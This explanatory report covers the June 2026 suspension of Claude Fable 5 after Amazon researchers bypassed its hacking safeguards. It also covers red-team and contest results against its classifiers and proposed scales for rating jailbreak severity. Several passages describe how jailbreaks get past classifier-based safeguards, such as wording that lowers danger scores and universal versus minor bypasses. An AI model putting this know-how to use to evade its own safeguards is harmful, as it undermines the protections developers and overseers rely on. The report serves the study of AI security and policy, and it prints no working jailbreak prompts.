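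There is little sign of a similar improvement for hacking. Experts needed six hours to get past the safeguards of GPT-5.5, and they still found some universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. These figures are too few and too imprecise to establish a trend, and the testers may also have become more skilled. If attackers and safeguards improve at the same pace, the number of hours stays the same even though both have improved.

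More capable models are not necessarily better at resisting attack. Davies found only a weak correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, with an R² of 0.097, so differences in ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation. He attributes gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. Conley and Chang cite research that links better scores on single-message benchmarks to more capable models and not to real progress in safety. These findings could both be true, because a more capable model may recognise crude requests more reliably, and so score better on a benchmark, while a skilled attacker with a few hours gets through much as before.

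Getting past safeguards now takes much more effort on the few subjects where developers have invested most, chiefly biological and other weapons of mass destruction. On other subjects, the effort has risen much less, or not measurably. No system has yet proved unbreakable. Davies reported in December 2025 that the institute had broken every system it had tested, and the congressional auditors did the same the following spring without unusual methods.

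### How many people try

All of these tests measure what happens when someone paid to break a safeguard tries to do so. None measures how many real users try, how many stop at the first refusal, or how many succeed without the company noticing. Developers could partly answer these questions from their own records, but outsiders see only the cases that developers or the police choose to disclose.

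Some people do try to use chatbots to plan attacks or build weapons. ABC News notes that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, according to the authorities, and that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) mentions OpenAI's statement that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That is a little over two a day, but it counts only what OpenAI decided to report. It may include people who never got past a safeguard, and it leaves out anyone the company missed.

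The same test result can mean very different levels of protection, depending on who tries to bypass a safeguard and how long they persist. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 hours to bypass. If 50 people a year seriously want help with a bombing and nearly all of them would persist that long, it stops hardly anyone. If 5,000 people are idly curious and give up after ten minutes, it stops almost all of them, though few of them would have hurt anybody.

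Hassan has also proposed requiring companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement. The count of detected attempts would then depend less on each company's own policy. The requirement would reveal much less about successful bypasses, because a jailbreak that gets past a company's safeguards may well get past the systems that look for people to report.

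## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

GAO's attack plans have so far led to a promised Senate hearing. In June 2026, a bypass with much milder results led to the withdrawal of one of the world's most capable AI models within two days of senior officials learning of it. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone until July 1. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) described the ban as the government's first use of export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

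### One model in two versions

Anthropic had introduced a model of this kind, Mythos Preview, in April. It could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so the company gave it only to organisations that would use it to repair their own systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports 12 launch partners, all American technology or financial firms, and about 40 software companies that joined later.

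On June 9 Anthropic released a successor in two versions. It gave Mythos 5, which lacks the safeguards against hacking, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and released Fable 5, which has them, to the general public. The two versions have the same weights, the parameters a model learns in training, so anyone who completely bypassed Fable's safeguards would in effect have Mythos.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests of both versions. In one, models tried to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a version of the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4 percent, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's most capable public model. Britain's AI Security Institute judged Mythos 5 capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once inside them.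 Anthropic nevertheless put the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, because it still needed human help to complete large operations.

When Fable's safeguards flag a request about hacking, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead, so the user should get no more help than that older model already gave. On launch day, Fortune (2026) reported that Fable gave all the answers in at least 95 percent of sessions.

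### How the safety margin works

Fable's main protection against hacking requests is a pair of filters. The first, a probe, monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation for signs of a cyberattack. If it detects any, the second filter, a separate language model trained as a classifier, decides whether to block the conversation, based partly on the probe's result.

It is difficult to decide where to draw the line because much security work is dual-use, meaning it helps both attackers and defenders. After the relaunch, Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers are meant to distinguish.

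| Category | Examples | Intended response from Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power plant | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, authorised break-in tests | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple flaws | Allow, with some false alarms |

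A classifier that blocked only the top two categories would miss some dangerous requests, because it cannot classify every request correctly. Anthropic therefore also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also weakens jailbreaks. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and requests that should score 60 or more are harmful. An attacker finds wording that lowers any score by 20 points. A harmful request that should score 70 now scores 50, so it gets through if the classifier blocks from 60 upwards, but not if it blocks from 30 upwards. The wording still works for a request that should score 45, which now scores 25, but that request was probably harmless. Wording that lowered scores by 50 points would get the harmful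 request past the lower threshold too. The margin also means that honest users whose requests score between 30 and 60 get answers from the weaker model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds minor jailbreaks to the narrow and universal kinds. Minor jailbreaks bypass safeguards only for requests within the safety margin, or sometimes for the ambiguous requests just beyond it.

The large margin annoyed cybersecurity defenders. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they joked on launch day about Fable's refusals to do basic defensive work.

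### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion invested, and offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. Amazon researchers tested Fable in launch week, found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

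Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that someone else had publicly claimed a jailbreak soon after the launch, and that Anthropic disputed the claim.

Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. In a post quoted by the Miami Herald, David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that "Dario refused." An official told Axios that the government had talked to the company for hours. Digital Today describes three calls involving about six senior officials and reports that Bessent told Amodei he was making the wrong decision.

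An Anthropic source gave Axios a different account, saying the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. Another source told Herrera and Nolan that nothing before then had suggested the government saw Fable as such a threat. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told officials about the planned launch several times and they had not objected.

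These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides describe calls before the order in which Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and officials disagreed. Anthropic already knew about the bypass from Amazon, but says it had no earlier notice of the government's view and no detailed evidence. Fixing the problem in 90 minutes was hardly realistic, since the company announced a working fix 18 days later. But it could have paused Fable while it worked on a fix. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

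Anthropic and the administration had reasons to distrust each other. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the administration had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

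### An export rule for a chatbot

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but this one covered every foreign national in the world.

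Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

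The order led to a global shutdown even though it did not forbid Americans to use Fable. Under American export law, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of everyone who used the models, including its own staff, and it had no reliable way to check this in real time.

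Even a good check for foreign nationals would have left the company exposed to the criminal and civil penalties in Lutnick's letter. If Fable had 100 million users, half of them foreign nationals, a check that caught 99 percent of the foreign nationals would still have missed half a million. Many businesses also build a model into their own tools, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out, so a foreign employee might use Fable without logging in to Anthropic's service. The order took effect immediately, and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models. Its other models stayed available.

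Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or source code, so the company has released no technology. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export. As Mayer Brown notes, Congress was considering a bill to extend controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it. The military intelligence regulation also names particular countries, so it is a weak basis for excluding Canadian civilians.

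Commerce's best reply is probably that others can copy the model's abilities from its answers. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained of Chinese companies doing this. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule does not cover the release of the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

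### What the bypass unlocked

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday night, called the flaws minor and already known. The company later reported that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

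Outside experts mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the technique easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. According to CyberScoop's account of her review, Fable refused at first and the researchers then needed several manual steps, so "easy" seems to mean that the bypass took little skill, not that it worked instantly.

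Alex Stamos, another security specialist, had spoken to the technical staff involved and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). More than 100 security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They wrote that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. That claim fits the Amazon findings better than the Firefox test, in which Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8.

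Officials had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, but the press accounts do not give the agency's reasoning. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The basis for that suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set.

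Anthropic apparently focused on the outputs the bypass had produced, which added almost no marginal risk. Officials seem to have worried more about what the safeguard still blocked, since someone who could get one forbidden result with a little effort might get a worse one with a little more.

Anthropic's evidence on the first question is strong, but its description of the incident was somewhat generous to its own product. It called the result a borderline case for the safeguards and routine defensive work. Yet it later classed exploit development as high-risk dual use and said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A demonstration of how to exploit a flaw comes close to that, even though security teams write such demonstrations to understand and repair flaws. The safeguard probably failed at something it was meant to do, and the failure did little harm because the result was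 available elsewhere.

### The claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak

In its statement on June 12, Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable. Three days earlier, its system card had reported that red-teamers at Britain's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak within a few hours. It got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, the red-teamers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task by itself, but they could not reliably get it to complete long tasks.

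The claim is consistent with the test result because Anthropic's system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. Anthropic's own test tasks include developing ransomware and compromising a target system. The institute's method worked on a broad range of questions but was unreliable for whole tasks of that kind. Someone with a less demanding definition could fairly have called it universal for single questions.

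Anthropic also said in the statement that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced only benign answers or minor findings. This is harder to defend, because the institute had described "malicious agentic tool-calls", meaning harmful actions that the model took with software tools. Anthropic may have meant only reports since the launch, but it did not say so.

The institute's result was also provisional. The institute was still testing when Fable came out, and was changing its attack to work on longer tasks. It cautioned that its times did not measure Fable's strength relative to other models, since it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak on June 30.

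The system card reports several other tests, many of them on Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards very similar to Fable's.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
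| Private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | A Firefox exploit, plus some simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

The same automated attacker completed 57 percent of the tasks on Opus 4.8 and 73 percent on Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards in place. Fable's safeguards were much stronger against this attacker than those of its predecessors.

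The contests are less reassuring than their size suggests. Participants could not automate their attacks through direct access to the model or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, both of which help a real attacker. They also had to complete a task to succeed, whereas the institute reported partial successes too. These differences probably explain some of the contrast between three days of expert work and 1,000 hours of public attempts.

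Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to hold forever. It planned to find and close any universal jailbreak that became public, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. The decision to release Fable therefore depended on responding quickly to bypasses as well as making them difficult. The government's order came before anyone had seen how well that response worked.

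### The return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, for talks with the White House. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

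On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable remained restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if the government was relying on access safeguards, because it could vet the listed organisations but not the whole public.

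Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30. He had received three commitments from Anthropic, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- to look for security risks proactively and address them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Commerce may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) adds that the department had re-evaluated the risk that the models would be diverted to the wrong users. Officials had reportedly asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass, but they accepted a promise to find and fix bypasses. None of the reported conditions specifies how hard a bypass must be.

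Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access both to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security and to those models' safeguards. It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

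The technical fix was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic said that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, a user who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The 99 percent figure applies only to that technique. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

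The new classifier also makes Fable block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. Suppose people send Fable a million harmless coding requests a day, and the new classifier wrongly flags an additional 0.5% of them. Opus 4.8 would then answer 5,000 requests a day that Fable could have answered better.

The new classifier added little protection against the specific behaviour that Amazon reported, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The classifier may help more by making it harder to start with a harmless-looking result and work towards a dangerous one, but Anthropic published no measurement of that.

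### Whether the government was right

The case for the government begins with what officials could know on June 12. Anthropic had said for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards. Then a company that had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, and so had little reason to exaggerate, reported bypassing those safeguards within days. Officials could not be sure the bypass would be limited to minor flaws, and the British institute's unfinished tests gave them some reason to think experts might get further.

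Waiting could also have been the worse mistake, because a company can switch a model back on after two weeks, but an attacker who has used it to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software keeps that knowledge. Withdrawal took full effect at once because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. The pressure also led Anthropic to strengthen the safeguard and promise the government earlier access to its models.

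However, the evidence soon pointed to a minor bypass, and the government's case is weak if judged by marginal risk. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases of leading models. It was probably not exaggerating much, because the British institute had broken every system it had tested by the end of 2025, and many of those bypasses unlocked more than a few known flaws.

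The order was also much broader than the problem. Mythos 5 had no comparable hacking safeguards for its partners to bypass, so Amazon's finding gave no new reason to take it away from them. Officials may have had other reasons, such as the dispute over the partner list. Nationality does not distinguish attackers from defenders either. An American criminal could have used the same technique, while foreign companies lost a tool for repairing their own software. Nolan reported that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals and researchers in his country had been using Fable.

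The process made the decision hard to trust. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence before the order, and Commerce published neither the letter nor a standard for judging jailbreaks. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some export limits on AI may be justified, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility towards Anthropic raised questions about its motives. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which makes it less likely that officials were concerned only with Anthropic. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might now tell the government less about their models. If they do, officials would learn about the next serious bypass later.

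A pause of a few days was defensible on the evidence officials had that Friday, since they faced a powerful model and an unexplained failure of its main protection. The case for the order became much weaker once testers repeated Amazon's results on older models. Ordering the suspension of Fable alone while government experts examined the report would have dealt with the same uncertainty and caused less disruption. It is not clear that any existing law would have allowed this, which may be why officials used one written for exports.

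### The two versions after July

Anthropic kept releasing its most capable models in two versions, but adjusted what the public version blocks. It narrowed the safety margin for biology, and reported that Fable 5's updated classifier now blocks far fewer harmless biology requests than at launch. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to block the same risky dual-use requests as Fable 5, but allowed it to do some vulnerability discovery. Finding flaws was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, so Fable 5.1 may now routinely allow part of the behaviour that led to the shutdown.

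On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again a single model with different safeguards. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable has strong protections for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Three weeks after the release, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

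## Scales for rating a jailbreak

Anthropic and US officials disagreed for much of June 2026 about how serious one bypass was, and they had no common scale for rating it. In the first days of July, Anthropic published an early version of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak.

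### How the scoring works

The level depends on scores for four properties of the jailbreak, which Anthropic calls axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | Output at expert level, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
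| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | A single software flaw | Many different targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

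Capability gain is the marginal risk of a single jailbreak, and the quality of the output affects it. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the real ones, so the score drops.

Ease of weaponization measures how easily someone can copy a bypass, and discoverability measures how easily someone can find it. Suppose experts need three months to find a prompt, but anyone who pastes it into the chatbot gets a working attack. The jailbreak scores high on ease of weaponization from the start, but low on discoverability until somebody posts the prompt.

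The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. However, if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or public it is. Assessors may use their judgement to raise the provisional level but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: an output that is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; a weakness that will take a long time to fix; and a combination with other unfixed jailbreaks that makes the risk materially worse. It is unclear whether assessors could also raise a jailbreak whose capability gain was zero.

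*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the draft's examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4, and a textbook example of SQL injection, an old way of tricking a website's database, is rated CJS-0.

Because the assessor adds the scores, the level can depend heavily on whether the capability gain is zero or slightly above it. A broad, easy and public jailbreak with no gain is CJS-0. If the assessor finds even a slight gain, the high scores on the other three axes also count, and the level could jump. Multiplying the scores would avoid this jump. The assessor can use judgement only to raise a level, so they can't correct one that seems too high.

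### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in Log4j, a widely used Java logging tool. The US standards agency NIST gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software flaws (Beraud, 2024).

Suppose someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell, which no other tool or model could find at the time. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into a vast number of computers before anyone knew to defend them. If the technique worked only for this one flaw, it would rate zero for breadth. But an assessor could still raise the level, because one of Anthropic's reasons for raising it is an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

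Now suppose that someone uses the same jailbreak today and the model gives the same answer. The flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so the baseline has changed and the capability gain is zero. The scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Log4Shell's CVSS score of 10 does not fall in this way, because it describes the flaw itself, and a server left unpatched since 2021 is still vulnerable. But the CJS level reflects only what the jailbreak adds, and an attacker doesn't need a jailbroken model to break into that server.

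### The Amazon bypass scored twice

The table gives illustrative scores for the technique that Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5, first based on Anthropic's account of the facts, and then assuming the technique had led Fable to flaws that no other public model could find. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published any scores.

| Axis | Anthropic's account | Assuming a real capability gain |
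|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same code | High: Fable finds flaws that other public models miss |
| Breadth | Not scored | Low to medium: several flaws, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Medium: little skill, but several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Low to medium: found within days, but reported privately |
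| Level | CJS-0 | Perhaps CJS-2, with reasons to consider CJS-3 |

Capability gain accounts for the whole difference. Posting the technique online would have raised its discoverability to the maximum. On Anthropic's account the level would still have been zero, but on the other assumption a medium jailbreak would have become considerably worse.

The case for zero also has support from outside Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the outside specialist who read Amazon's report, said that Anthropic was not paying her. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), she argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Her argument supports a low score if the gain is zero. If the gain were real, the same argument would be a reason to raise the level, because a weakness that is part of a useful ability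 is hard to fix. Anthropic did block the technique within weeks, but this caused more false alarms.

The zero rating is only as reliable as the search for more serious results. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Testers would have had to try the technique on much harder software, then give the same tasks to other models, to settle officials' apparent worry about what it might unlock next.

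The wording of the accounts also leaves some room for dispute, because a "demonstration" of an exploit can be anything from an input that crashes a program to a script that takes over a server. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides this range into four levels according to how much work remains before an attacker can use the result. Public descriptions of Amazon's demonstration are too vague to place it on such a scale.

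### The CNAS axes and a standing process

On June 26, days before Anthropic published its draft, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed different axes. In CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum recommends that the government judge each jailbreak by:

- universality: whether it works for one prompt, for many in one field, or for many across several fields
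- depth: whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent
- unlocks: how dangerous the result is, from things people can already get to severe harms otherwise out of reach
- diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt

CNAS's "unlocks" is close to Anthropic's "capability gain", and its "universality" is close to "breadth", although CNAS also counts fields other than hacking. "Diffusion" covers "discoverability" and part of "ease of weaponization", since a published prompt ranks above a published technique that takes skill to apply.

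The CJS scale has no direct equivalent of depth, and Fable's own test results suggest that it should have one. The British institute's jailbreak worked for single questions but was unreliable for long tasks, and an assessor using the CNAS axes could record that difference. Anthropic points out that a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack, but a technique could work for 20 kinds of question and still fail whenever the model has to do three things in a row.

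Hayum gives no points and no formula for combining the axes. That avoids the jump at zero, but two assessors who agreed on all four axes could still disagree about overall severity.

CNAS would also put the government in charge of the assessment, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA running a permanent process for new jailbreaks. They would reproduce the reported attack and its variants, try it on other developers' models, rate its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide what to make public. They would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Hayum argues that the lead changes quickly. Anthropic's classifiers did well in January 2026, but in February the British institute developed a method that made jailbreaks easier to find.

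Trying the attack on other models would have been the most useful step in June. That test showed that other models could also produce Amazon's results, and government experts could probably have run it within a few days.

Publishing a technique makes the jailbreak more severe on both scales, so control over publication matters. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends that testers consider factors such as how well an attack transfers to other models and whether anyone can patch the weakness before they release details.

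### Lessons from CVSS

The software industry has used CVSS for nearly two decades to rate flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes a similar scale for jailbreaks but warns against using it the way CVSS was used. Its author helped found a competing project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), and so has some interest in the question.

A CVSS base score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory. It leaves out whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can reach the affected computer, and what that computer does. Many organisations used the score alone to decide what to repair first. The essay cites research that found this worked no better than picking flaws at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision framework that considers more factors. In September 2026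 it also stopped publishing weekly lists of new flaws as part of a shift towards prioritisation, according to Geller's *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (2026).

Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that follow it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. The CJS scale has no axis for whether attackers are actually using a jailbreak, although Anthropic mentions active attacks on power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class. Chatbot developers should find actual use easier to measure than software makers do, because the conversations take place on their own servers, where they can search for a known technique.

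Like CVSS, the CJS scale also doesn't account for where an attack happens. The same jailbreak does far more damage to a company whose AI agent can change its production systems than to one with a customer-service chatbot. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale that grades the worst action an agent took, using the record of its actions. In one test, a defence that had apparently stopped every attack still let through an action outside the agent's proper scope. This kind of grade is more informative about a particular company, but someone must first attack that company's agent or a copy of it.

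### Developers who grade themselves

Resilient Cyber's main concern is who owns the scale. If the companies whose models are being tested maintain it, outsiders will doubt the ratings as they would doubt software makers' ratings of their own flaws. The essay favours moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, the security organisation behind AIVSS, though AIVSS's founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

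The rule against lowering a level offers limited protection because it applies only after the assessor has scored the axes, and those scores are judgements. A developer that wants a low level can get one just by concluding that the capability gain is zero.

Developers are well placed to rate a jailbreak because they usually hear of it first and know most about the model. If they publish their rubric, others can challenge their score one axis at a time. Government assessors may also have motives of their own, as critics of the June order suspected. It is probably best for the developer to propose a score quickly and for an outside body to repeat the comparison with other models, since the whole rating can depend on that comparison.

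Even neutral experts will often disagree on a rating. Saebo and colleagues had three security specialists use their four-level scale, with detailed instructions. Two specialists rating the same item chose the same level only 52.5 percent of the time, though they agreed 82.4 percent of the time on whether it belonged in the upper or lower half of the scale.

The ratings did measure something real. When the researchers gave an AI model demonstration code with the highest rating, it completed 26 of 27 attacks, compared with 15 without the code. But a government that responded much more harshly to a CJS-3 rating than to a CJS-2 rating would be relying on a distinction that experts may not draw consistently.

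### When the baseline falls

Assessors who rate jailbreaks against a moving baseline, meaning whatever help is already available elsewhere, could eventually excuse every bypass. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models, and people know how to jailbreak both. An assessor could give the first jailbreak a zero because the second model offers the same help, and then give the second a zero because of the first. Neither company would have to fix anything, although together they had made a dangerous ability available to everyone.

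One solution is to compare a jailbroken model only with what other tools do without a jailbreak. Neither of the two bypasses could then be excused because the other exists. Anthropic's draft mentions scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources", but leaves unclear whether another jailbroken model counts. Anthropic also did not say whether the weaker models that matched Fable in June had needed a bypass.

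This solution has limits because some capable open-weight models rarely refuse. Saebo and colleagues tested three such models, which completed 59 to 64 percent of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. If an ability is available to everyone, patching one more jailbreak protects nobody, so a low score is correct.

The Log4Shell example makes a falling baseline look less harmful than it may be. Log4Shell's score falls largely because scanners now find the flaw and owners can repair it. A baseline can also fall because a second dangerous tool has appeared, which leaves defenders no better off. The CJS scale does not distinguish these cases, but an assessor could do so by recording why the gain fell and reporting the total danger next to the CJS level.

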